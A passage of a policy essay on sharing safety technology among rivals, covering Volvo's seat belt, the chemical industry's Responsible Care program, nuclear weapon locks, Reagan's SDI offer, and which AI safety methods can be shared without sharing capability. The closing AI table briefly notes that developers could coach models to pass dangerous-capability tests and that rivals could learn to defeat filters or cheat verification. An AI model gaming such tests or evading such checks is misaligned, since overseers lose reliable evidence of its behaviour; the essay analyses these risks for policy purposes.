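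These mandates put belts in the cars of people who had never asked for them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later estimated that 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries occurred in cars from the 1966 to 1968 model years, and 25 to 30 percent fewer in those from 1969 and 1970. These estimates include the effect of all the new safety standards, such as energy-absorbing steering columns. Most Americans left their belts unfastened, so the belts could have provided only a small part of their potential benefit.

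### Getting people to wear them

Volvo had some success raising belt use without a law. In Sweden, 25 to 30 percent of people in the front seats of Volvos wore belts in the mid-1960s, and about 40 percent did in the early 1970s. The company then made two improvements standard, a reel that let the wearer lean forward but locked in an emergency and a light that reminded people to buckle up. Bohlin calculated that the reel increased belt use by about 25 percent and the reminder by 64 percent. He was surprised that the reminder worked better. By the end of 1974, about 70 percent of people in the front seats of recent Volvos wore belts voluntarily.

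Other carmakers could have copied these features, but American experience suggests they would not have been enough. In a 1978 survey of 84,000 American motorists that Bohlin cites, 44.6 percent of Volvo drivers were wearing belts, compared with 18.5 percent of motorists in all cars that had them. More comfortable belts probably explain some of the difference, but people who worried about safety were also more likely to buy a Volvo.

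In 1970 the Australian state of Victoria became the first place in the world to require people to wear seat belts. Bohlin believed that his study of 28,000 accidents had played a decisive part in the decision.

American regulators first tried to enforce belt use through the car itself. For the 1974 model year, NHTSA effectively required new cars to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. More people buckled up, but the device infuriated drivers, who sometimes had to fasten a belt around a bag of groceries to start the car, and some had it disconnected. In October 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring the interlock or a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

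The interlock was technically simple and worked as intended, but its users had the political power to get rid of it. Volvo's reminder light was far less forceful, which may be why people tolerated it.

Sweden required people in the front seats to wear belts from January 1975. Belt use in recent Volvos rose to about 95 percent that year. By 1979 it was about 80 percent in the average Swedish car and 90 percent in Volvos. The law did not cover the back seat, where only about 5 percent of passengers wore belts. The size of the gap suggests that the law was the main reason for it, though some people also thought the back seat was safe enough without a belt.

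Volvo compared accidents from before and after the law and found that severe and fatal injuries fell by 45 percent among drivers and 67 percent among front-seat passengers. Belt use in its sample rose from about 50 to just over 90 percent. If a belt prevents 68 percent of severe injuries, that increase should reduce them by a little over 40 percent, which is close to the figure for drivers. The drop among passengers is too large for the law alone to explain, and chance may have played a part. An official nationwide analysis found a much smaller effect, about a 12 percent reduction in deaths of car occupants, but it included many older cars, some with poor belts or none.

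In Germany, the fine for not wearing a seat belt mattered more than the law requiring one. The country made wearing a belt compulsory in 1976 without a fine, and critics called the rule an attack on personal freedom. Belt use was still around 60 percent in 1984. That August the government introduced a fine of 40 marks, and use rose to more than 90 percent, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA).

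New York passed the first American law requiring adults to wear seat belts in July 1984, and belt use in the state rose from under 20 percent to more than half within months. Most other states soon followed, though New Hampshire still does not require adults to wear belts. Cohen and Einav found that belt use rose most where police could stop a car for a missing belt alone, and they found little sign that belted drivers took more risks. National belt use climbed from about 14 percent in 1983 to nearly 70 percent in the late 1990s, and was about 91 percent in 2024, according to NHTSA's survey.

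A short calculation shows how much depended on this second step. Suppose that f is the share of cars with belts, w is the share of people who wear them when they can, and e is the share of deaths that a belt prevents. Belts then prevent this share of the deaths that would otherwise occur:

f × w × e

If every car has belts and wearing one cuts the risk of death by 45 percent, as NHTSA estimates, the 18.5 percent wearing rate in the 1978 survey would prevent about 8 percent of deaths. A 91 percent rate would prevent about 41 percent. The true gain is probably somewhat different, because people who refuse to wear belts tend to have more serious crashes. But most of the benefit in the United States came from getting people to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

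### What the free patent changed

Volvo's patent could have restricted American carmakers only until July 1979, because US patents then lasted 17 years from grant. For the first few of those years, the free design made little difference outside Volvo, since most competitors either did not want belts or chose another kind.

The patent became more important when governments began to require belts. Manufacturers who changed to a single joined belt in the 1970s did not have to pay Volvo, and regulators could favor the layout without handing one company a monopoly. If Volvo had demanded high royalties, carmakers that opposed the mandates would have had another argument against the requirement. They might also have kept separate lap and shoulder belts for longer, and even fewer people would probably have buckled up. These benefits of the free patent are plausible, but neither Bohlin nor Volvo names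 a regulator or competitor that decided differently because of it.

Volvo Cars estimates that the three-point belt has saved more than a million lives and credits many of them to its decision to share the design. In *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts*, the company says that almost every car in the world had the belt "very soon", which the record in Sweden, Germany and the United States does not support. The estimate counts everyone saved by a three-point belt, regardless of which company made it or whether a law required the person to wear it. Most of those people would presumably have survived even if Volvo had charged a modest fee, since manufacturers would have paid it once the law required belts.

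Volvo also gave away its accident data, which may have done more good than the patent. Bohlin, describing his own work, said that as far as he understood, his 1967 results influenced the Australian laws and helped persuade American regulators to keep their new requirement for shoulder belts. His account is plausible because a government considering whether to make millions of people wear belts needed evidence that belts worked, and few other organizations had records of so many accidents in which some people wore a three-point belt and others did not.

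## The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Responsible Care is a program in which chemical companies, many of them competitors, agree on common safety and environmental practices and help each other carry them out. National trade associations run it, and those in the United States and Canada require their members to take part. These companies had a stronger reason than Volvo to care about their competitors' safety, because an accident at one chemical plant could damage the whole industry's reputation.

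### One reputation for everyone

On 3 December 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, put the death toll at 3,000 to 10,000, the highest of any industrial accident on record.

Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said that Bhopal was an issue for the industry, not just for his company. Anderson had an interest in saying so, but his competitors agreed. Dave Buzzelli of Dow Chemical said that a company could have "the best performance in the world" and still suffer from somebody else's accident. Insurers grew wary of anyone who handled chemicals, even if the work posed no danger to the public.

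Dow had noticed before Bhopal that its reputation depended partly on the industry's. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey by Dow's Canadian branch in the early 1980s. People within six kilometers of a Dow plant had opinions about Dow itself, but people farther away judged it by their image of the industry. Chemical makers sell mostly to other businesses, so they had little fear of a consumer boycott. They worried more about strict new regulations and about finding people willing to work for them.

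Barnett and King used share prices to measure the industry's shared reputation. They collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. They followed the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each accident, and subtracted the change they would have expected given the movement of the overall stock market. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of the American program, and was negligible after the program began.

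A company that had an accident of its own typically lost about 1.4 percent, or more if an employee died. In the late 1980s, a competitor's accident therefore cost a company nearly as much as a fairly minor accident of its own.

Barnett and King checked whether investors had become calmer around 1990 simply because memories of Bhopal had faded, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at members' plants, which now did less harm to other firms. They suggest that members had become more open with their neighbors, so an accident was less of a shock, but they did not measure communication. Their result covers only investors' reactions to accidents, so the plants could have been just as dangerous as before.

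### From Canada to other countries

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1979, though it is often described as the industry's response to the Bhopal disaster five years later. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, had turned public opinion against the industry, the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions. A dozen members agreed to sign it in 1983, by which time people knew more about the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. Others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold them to it after an accident.

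In 1984 the association made the statement a condition of membership. Moffet and colleagues attribute the decision to both Bhopal and a poll that had shown wide distrust of the industry. Since Bhopal happened in December, the association either acted within four weeks or was already moving toward the requirement.

The detailed codes of practice came later. Experts from member companies drafted them, and a panel of 12 outsiders, including environmental and labor advocates, typically reviewed six or seven versions of each. Moffet and colleagues think Canada went first mainly because the heads of a few large companies pushed the others. The industry's small size also helped; the association had about 70 companies.

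The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, copied the idea. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, date its decision to 1988, but King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, say that members ratified the program in October 1989. The program absorbed some older work, including Chemtrec, a center that puts emergency crews in touch with chemical experts. Chemtrec had existed since 1972, and the association expanded it after Bhopal.

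Britain's chemical association also adopted the program in 1989 and later made it compulsory for members, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000). By 2000 the industry had versions of the program in 45 countries, but many associations did not require members to join, and many programs in developing countries had no outside checks.

### Codes, mutual aid and self-assessment

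The American program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with the local community, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, employee health, transport, and how customers handle products. One of the principles committed members to sharing their experience and offering help to others who make or use chemicals.

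The codes told companies what to do but not what to achieve. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Mutual aid was the part of Responsible Care most like giving a rival a safety technology. In Canada, chief executives met every quarter in six regional groups to compare progress and offer each other help. Large companies showed smaller ones how to set up systems for controlling toxic emissions, despite some early unease about helping competitors. They passed on this practical know-how in person and could do so without discussing the products they competed to sell. King and Lenox suggest that a large company might even give away a valuable technique if it gained more from a better industry reputation than from keeping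 the technique secret.

The program raised some concern under competition law, because rivals who meet regularly to agree on standards can also agree on prices. Canada's Competition Bureau reviewed the program twice and gave a favorable opinion both times. In the United States, antitrust rules made it harder for the association to punish members.

Each American member assessed its own progress, reported it once a year in a report signed by its chief executive, and set its own pace for carrying out the program's codes. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so for breaking the codes.

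Canadian members also began by grading themselves, and by 1994 those with at least three years in the association reported that they had put 98 percent of the code's elements into practice. That year the association started sending teams to check. Each team included industry experts, a representative of the outside panel and someone from the local community. Pressure from other executives also mattered. Brian Wastle, who ran the program, said that few chief executives could bear to admit failure in front of their peers. The association asked one company to leave for not doing enough to consult the public.

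Canadian members reduced their emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while producing more. Moffet and colleagues note that new laws and government programs were partly responsible. There was also no comparison group to indicate what the same companies would have done outside the program. American researchers could study this better because many American chemical companies never joined.

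### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox published the first large comparison in 2000. It covers 3,606 American plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and uses the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. To account for toxicity, they weighted each chemical according to the smallest spill that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

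The firms that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms, as one would expect if they were protecting a shared reputation. They also polluted more than was typical for their type of business. After the program began, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a tenth of the usual variation in firms' yearly improvement.

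This result is less certain than later summaries suggest. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak because few firms joined or left after 1990. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members were improving too. The study gives fairly good evidence that the program did not speed up members' improvement, and much weaker evidence that it slowed that improvement.

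Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, and if those that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join, the program will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, pressure on Dow over a plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the program too. But that pressure would not directly change how much the Louisiana plant polluted.

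A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, covering 1988 to 2001, found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to almost four years of that decline.

The exact figure depends on the method. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction from membership, and only some versions of the analysis showed an increase, of 7 to 9 percent. The method also assumes that a company doesn't transfer cleaner technology from one of its plants to another. Still, neither research team found any sign that the program reduced members' pollution.

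### Did members have fewer accidents?

The results for accidents were more encouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and counts 304 accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to the hospital. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction.

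In the raw figures, however, members' plants had more accidents than other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 members' plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. The benefit appears only after they correct for the kind of company that joins, using the share of a company's toxic emissions that it had to reduce by law. A company with a large share would have to clean up anyway, so it could join at little extra cost, but the share should not affect how often its plants had accidents.

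The estimate depends heavily on this correction, which implies that without the program, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the actual rate at other companies' plants. Members did tend to run more hazardous plants, but that is a very large difference. The estimate also barely reaches the weakest usual standard of statistical significance, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

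A simpler method, which matches each member's plant with a similar plant outside the program, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Compared with members' actual accident rate, this implies a fall of about 30 percent, which seems more believable. A reduction of that size would still save about $180 million a year in damage. The program probably prevented some accidents, but the number is uncertain.

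### Free riding

Accidents could fall without pollution falling, because companies had different reasons to reduce each. A company that avoids an explosion saves on repairs, insurance and lawsuits, and managers can often lower the risk by paying more attention to safety. Cutting routine emissions usually takes expensive new equipment. Many of the emissions were also legal, so companies saved little by reducing them.

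A simple inequality shows when a selfish member would follow one of the codes:

P + s × H + q × V > c

- P is what the company itself saves by following the code, such as repair costs.
- H is the damage to the whole industry's reputation that it would prevent, and s is the company's share of that damage.
- V is the value of being a member, and q is the chance that the association catches and expels a member that ignores the code.
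- c is the cost of following the code.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting emissions would cost a company $10 million and save it nothing directly, but would spare the industry $100 million in reputational damage. A company that bears 2 percent of the damage gains only $2 million, so it will not act, although the industry would be $90 million better off if it did. A larger company that bears 15 percent gains $15 million and will act without any pressure. If membership is worth $20 million and a member that doesn't cut emissions has a 50 percent chance of expulsion, the smaller company's gain from acting rises to $12 million, so it will act too.

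When q is zero, the smaller company does best by joining for the good name and ignoring the code. Economists call this free riding, because the company benefits from the other members' efforts without contributing. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies two more problems. The worst companies may be the most eager to join, since they have the most to hide, and members may make less effort once they have the label. Members of the American program were dirtier than average, which fits the first of these problems, although dirty companies may also have joined to learn from cleaner ones.

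Companies could free ride even without joining. Barnett and King found that non-members gained as much as members when the program made accidents less damaging to other firms. Membership did bring some private rewards. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members faced fewer planned government safety inspections. This made membership more valuable, but it gave members no reason to follow the codes as long as nobody expelled those who didn't.

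Some companies that hold back would gladly do their part if they could be sure their competitors were doing the same, and regular meetings between executives can reassure them. This may be one reason peer pressure seems to have worked better in Canada, where the group was smaller and outsiders began checking earlier.

Expelling members also has a drawback, because an expelled company keeps making chemicals and its next accident will hurt the remaining members just as much. Canadian officials worried that they would lose influence over the companies that most needed it.

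American nuclear power companies avoided this problem. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and is backed by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member's plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute could therefore threaten a bad plant with a penalty worse than expulsion. The chemical association had no comparable arrangement, and protecting its members from regulation was one of its main purposes.

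### Outside certification

The American association introduced a voluntary review by other companies in 1996 and announced a much larger reform in 2002. From 2005, members had to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems, with all first audits due by the end of 2007.

According to a federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King and Lenox's critical research played a direct role in improving the program. The industry replied that the critics were describing the old version. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, speaking for the industry, pointed to the new management system, a mandatory security program with outside verification, and praise for Responsible Care at a United Nations summit in Johannesburg. Lenox answered that the industry was getting cleaner mainly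 because of public pressure and more efficient production.

Yosie had a fair point, since the data on pollution and accidents ended before the new rules took effect. But later studies offer little evidence that the reform worked. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no clear effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so this study could have missed a modest improvement.

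One likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but the company still chooses the goals, so a plant with high emissions can pass. The reform also came late, when much of what the auditors could have enforced was already compulsory. According to Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002.

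As of 2013, American members had to renew their certificates every three years and publish their environmental data. They could combine the audit with one for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. By then the program had spread to about 60 countries. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers set up a similar program. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran noted that there was no evidence at the time that any such program reduced accidents. Their own study later provided some, but they still advised governments to use self-regulation to supplement the law rather than replace it.

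## When a safety feature can be separated from capability

Large chemical companies could show smaller ones how to control toxic emissions without discussing the products they competed to sell. Weapons laboratories often can't do the same, because many of their safeguards are part of the weapon.

Separability is the degree to which a giver can hand over a safety feature without also handing over capability or secrets. In a fully separable transfer, the recipient becomes less likely to have an accident, gains nothing else that worries the giver, and keeps its own secrets. Few transfers meet that standard. Four questions help to find where a transfer falls short:

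- Can the giver describe the feature without describing the design it protects? If not, the giver has to reveal part of its own weapon or product.
- Does the feature make the recipient's system more powerful or more usable? A lock adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power, but commanders will move a locked bomb more readily. RAND raises the same worry about AI, warning that "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese developers drive faster.
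- Does knowing how the feature works help anyone defeat the giver's own safeguard? This includes thieves and third countries that might learn about it from the recipient.
- Must the recipient open its own system to the giver in order to fit the feature? If so, the recipient's secrets are at risk too.

The answers vary widely among early and late permissive action links (PALs), environmental sensing devices (ESDs) and three other safety technologies:

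| Technology | Can the giver describe it without the protected design? | Does it add power or usability? | Does it help defeat the giver's safeguard? | Must the recipient open its system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early PAL | Yes: a coded lock is a general idea | A little: commanders can scatter locked weapons | No: knowing that a code exists does not reveal it | No: its own engineers can fit a lock |
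| Late PAL | No: the protection is deep inside the warhead | Somewhat: owners may keep more weapons assembled | Yes: a thief could use the details on a stolen American bomb | Yes, if foreign engineers help to fit it |
| ESD | Partly: the principle is simple, but the settings depend on the missile | A little: weapons that resist accidents are easier to keep ready | Possibly: someone could try to imitate the signals of flight | Yes, if foreigners help: they need the missile's flight data |
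| Guards and fences | Yes: they also protect banks and factories | Hardly: they protect weapons in storage | A little: users learn what a detector misses | Not the weapon, but site plans show where it is |
| Collision warning | Yes: a time and a distance reveal little about the radars | A little: military satellites survive longer | A little: many warnings together show what the sensors can see | No: the operator only has to read it |
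| Seat belt | Yes: the rest of the car hardly matters | Hardly: belted drivers seem to take few extra risks | No: nobody gains by defeating a competitor's belt | No: a competitor can fit it in its own factory |

One bad answer can be enough to stop a transfer, so adding up the good and bad answers would be misleading. American officials who feared that China would learn to bypass American PALs would not have changed their minds because of good answers to the other questions.

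### Newer safeguards and different forms of transfer

Early and late PALs served the same purpose, but the early ones were much easier to separate from the weapon. The first locks were close to accessories, and moving them deep inside the weapon made them both better and much harder to share.

Other safeguards may well become hard to share separately too, because engineers who want to stop people from removing a safety feature will build it into the system. One-point safety is an extreme case. It depends on the design of the warhead itself, so there is no separate part to share.

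Separability also depends on what the giver hands over. The publicly known fact that a modern PAL disables the weapon after too many wrong codes does not help a thief much, but a drawing of the mechanism might help a great deal. The giver can explain the principle of an ESD without seeing the recipient's missile, but it needs flight data to help choose the settings.

Transfers that reveal less are usually also less useful. When the American military added error estimates to its collision warnings in 2010, the warnings became both more useful and more revealing. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether safety can be separated from capability in a particular transfer than in a technology as a whole.

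### Reagan's offer to share a missile shield

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a safeguard that did badly on nearly all of these questions. It was a research program, announced in 1983, for shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space. Reagan offered to share it with the Soviet Union at the 1985 Geneva summit, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

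They met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Both governments' records of the talks are now public, and the National Security Archive (2006) found no direct contradictions between them.

According to the State Department's record, Reagan read out a prepared response to two Soviet fears on the first afternoon. One was that the United States would use its defenses to attack the Soviet Union from space. Reagan replied that this was not their purpose and that ballistic missiles were a quicker and surer way to hit targets on the ground. The other was that the United States would launch a first strike and use its shield to stop the retaliation. Reagan said the United States could not do this and did not intend to. He proposed a treaty that would eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles and commit the United States to sharing "the benefits of strategic defense".

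At the end of the session, Reagan suggested that both countries go ahead with their own research, and that the Soviets could share their solution if it turned out better. Gorbachev answered that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that giving away advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution, and it would not happen." Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev told him he probably did not know what the project contained.

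The next morning Reagan said the United States had proposed a binding treaty on sharing the research, and would share it "out of our own self-interest". He argued that the technology would threaten nobody if everyone had it. According to the State Department's record, Gorbachev returned to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited missile defenses. He said its negotiators had concluded that trying to build such defenses would only fuel the arms race.

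By the last session, Reagan and Gorbachev were close to an agreement. Their countries would halve their long-range nuclear forces in five years, eliminate at least the ballistic missiles in the next five, and stay in the ABM Treaty for all ten. At one point the two men agreed that they could eliminate all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep its SDI testing in the laboratory for those ten years. According to the State Department, he said that accepting tests in space would help the United States build a system able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces. Reagan refused to accept the limit, and they left without a deal.

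At the end, Reagan and Gorbachev argued about the tests, not about Reagan's offer to share the technology. But Gorbachev would have had less reason to worry about the tests if he had believed the offer.

### Why the shield was also an offensive advantage

A shield can help an attacker, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each side has 6,000 warheads, and 5,000 getting through would destroy 90 percent of the victim's weapons. Also suppose the United States has a shield that can stop 1,000 warheads.

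The shield would be almost useless against a full Soviet attack, because 5,000 warheads would still get through. But if the United States attacked first, the Soviet Union would have only 600 warheads left, and the shield could stop them all. Even an imperfect shield could therefore make it safer for its owner to start a nuclear war.

Giving the Soviet Union an identical shield would not solve the problem. Each side could still get 5,000 warheads through in a first strike and stop the 600 fired in retaliation. In a crisis, both would have reason to attack first and to fear that the other was about to. Reagan's claim that shared defenses would threaten nobody is wrong when both sides keep large arsenals.

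His claim is much stronger once the arsenals are small. If each side had 1,000 warheads and a shield that could stop 1,000, neither could gain anything by attacking. If no missiles were left, a shield would be an inexpensive precaution. Reagan saw it this way, and compared it to the gas masks people kept after countries outlawed poison gas.

The risk was greatest while the missiles were being cut. If both sides had been down to 1,000 warheads and only the United States had a shield, it could have attacked without fear of missile retaliation. The American proposal barred both countries from deploying defenses until the ballistic missiles were gone. But several years of tests in space would have helped the United States deploy a shield quickly if the agreement broke down after the Soviet Union had given up many of its missiles. Gorbachev therefore had good reason to want strict limits on testing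 during the cuts.

Gorbachev's statements about the danger of SDI are hard to reconcile. On the first day he told Reagan that it did not worry him militarily and that the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical". His scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a shield cheaply, the National Security Archive reports. The next day he described SDI as a threat to the whole Soviet nuclear force. He may have doubted that it would work but been unwilling to risk the country's security on that judgment. He also said that the Soviet people and their allies would not understand why he was cutting missiles while the ABM Treaty collapsed.

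The fear of attack from space was probably weaker. Pavel Palazhchenko, Gorbachev's interpreter, later called it ill-informed. In Reykjavik he heard the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov say that hitting targets on the ground from space would be extremely difficult and far too expensive.

Sharing a working missile shield would have meant sharing its sensors, software and interceptors. Soviet engineers could have used these to find weaknesses in the American shield, and probably to improve other weapons. The basic idea of a PAL could be explained in a speech, but a general description of a missile shield would have been of little use to anyone.

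### Why Gorbachev did not believe the promise

Reagan probably meant what he said about sharing the benefits of SDI, because he also brought it up in private, when he had no Soviet audience to impress. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show him telling his own advisers that the United States had argued for sharing those benefits "from the very first".

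But Reagan never settled what he was offering. In Reykjavik he spoke at different times of sharing the benefits of defense, the research and the defenses themselves. In the Soviet record, published in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks Part 4* (1993), he offers to turn over the results of the research. These offers could differ greatly. For example, the United States might share the benefits by shooting down missiles aimed at Moscow while keeping its designs secret, but the Soviet Union would then depend on its main enemy for protection.

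His staff were still looking for a way to share SDI. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, his national security adviser, John Poindexter, listed conditions for any such plan. It had to fit American policy on technology transfer, and nobody should be able to use it to get around the shield. The first condition would have seemed familiar to Gorbachev, who had just complained that the United States would not sell his country milk factories. The second would be hard to meet if the United States gave Soviet engineers the details of how the shield worked.

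After taking over Poindexter's job, Frank Carlucci described one plan in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*. An international body would control some of the defenses, while each country kept its own mainly ground-based ones. Carlucci thought this might convince the Soviets that the shield would protect them too, and so give them less reason to attack it in a crisis. The main drawback, he wrote, was what the Soviets would need to have for international control to be genuine. They would have had no reason to trust the shield unless their officers had a real say over it, and officers with that much say could perhaps have stopped it from working.

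The timing also weakened the promise. There was nothing to share yet, and Reagan admitted in the last session that the United States might never build SDI because of the cost. He would leave office in January 1989, long before the ten years were over. A treaty would have bound his successors only loosely, since the ABM Treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser at the talks, told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

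The National Security Archive asks what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer. Washington would have come under pressure to keep its promise, probably against fierce opposition from its own military. That might have shown that the promise was empty, or forced the government to work out a real plan. But Gorbachev would have had to start cutting his missiles before he knew whether Washington would deliver.

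### Is separability necessary, or enough?

Several cases fit the idea that states share safety technology when they can separate it from capability. The United States told the Soviet Union about a simple lock, sent collision warnings to China and Russia, and gave Pakistan fences but not PALs. The missile shield also fits, because it was hard to separate from offensive advantage, but it is weak evidence. The offer would probably have failed anyway, since the two leaders lacked trust, a working technology and an agreed way to share it.

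Separability is not enough. The answers were better for Volvo's seat belt than for the other five technologies, yet most American drivers still weren't wearing belts more than 20 years later. Collision warnings to China went unanswered for years. Countries can discuss protecting nuclear materials fairly easily without revealing a warhead, but NTI reports that rivalry between China and the United States has derailed their official work on it.

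A safety feature does not seem to need to be separable from capability to be shared. American experts helped France with warheads and missiles, where safety and capability were closely mixed. The Americans relied on "negative guidance", telling the French when an approach was wrong, but France still ended up with better weapons. The US government accepted this because France was an ally. American and Russian engineers later worked together on warhead safety by exchanging only unclassified information and letting the Russians build equipment themselves.

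These careful channels plausibly worked in the Russian projects by making the transfer more separable, but that doesn't describe the help to France, which gained capability as well as safety. The explanation also risks being circular, because almost any successful transfer can look separable afterward. To test it fairly, someone would have to answer the four questions before knowing whether the transfer had succeeded.

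The risk also depends on how advanced the recipient's technology is. A conversation about warhead safety could reveal little of value to Russia, which has a long record of nuclear tests, but a great deal to China or Pakistan. A giver can share a safety feature that is hard to separate from capability if the recipient already knows most of what might leak and keeps it from everyone else.

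## Which AI safety methods can be shared without sharing capability

AI safety methods range from ways of training a model to standard forms for reporting accidents. Some make a model better at almost everything, and others leave it unchanged. This table applies the four separability questions to seven methods. Most of them are for language models, which write text and computer code in response to requests.

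| Method | Can the giver describe it without its own model? | Does it add power or usability? | Does it help defeat the giver's safeguard? | Must the recipient open its system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Yes: the recipe works on any language model | A great deal: people prefer the trained model's answers | Hardly: attackers study the finished model | No: it can hire its own raters |
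| Training on written principles | Yes: the principles are ordinary text | Often: it can improve answers as well as manners | A little: the principles show what a model should refuse | No: it can write its own principles |
| Interpretability | Partly: tools are general, but findings describe a particular model | Sometimes: findings can inspire cheaper designs | Possibly: they may show which signals a developer watches | Yes, if foreigners help: they need the model's internals |
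| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes: the test is separate from the model | Yes, if a developer trains on the test | Possibly: a developer could coach a model to pass | Sometimes: outside testers may need special access |
| Filters | Yes: a filter is a separate program | A little: companies may release riskier models | Yes, if the giver shares the filter it uses | No: it can run the filter itself |
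| Verification methods | Partly: some depend on details of chips | Hardly: they confirm claims about a system | Possibly: a rival could learn how to cheat | Yes, but the two sides can limit what inspectors see |
| Incident reports | Usually: a report can leave out the design | Hardly: they describe failures | Yes, if the weakness is still there | No: it only has to read them |

### Training on human feedback

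A newly built language model is good at continuing a piece of text but often bad at doing what a user asks. Developers commonly fix this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people like. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this with its GPT-3 model and 40 contractors:

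1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The first model practiced writing answers that the reward model scored highly.

The training made the model safer in some ways. When a task required it to use only the supplied text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful.

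But the new model also became much more useful. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from a small version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was better at giving people what they wanted, although it contained no more knowledge than the large one. A method that makes small models this much more useful would be very valuable to a rival with few advanced chips.

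Researchers at Anthropic, another American AI company, soon reported similar results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Training with human feedback made small models worse at standard language tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the test gave no worked examples and equally well when it did. The training also improved the programming of models that had already learned to code.

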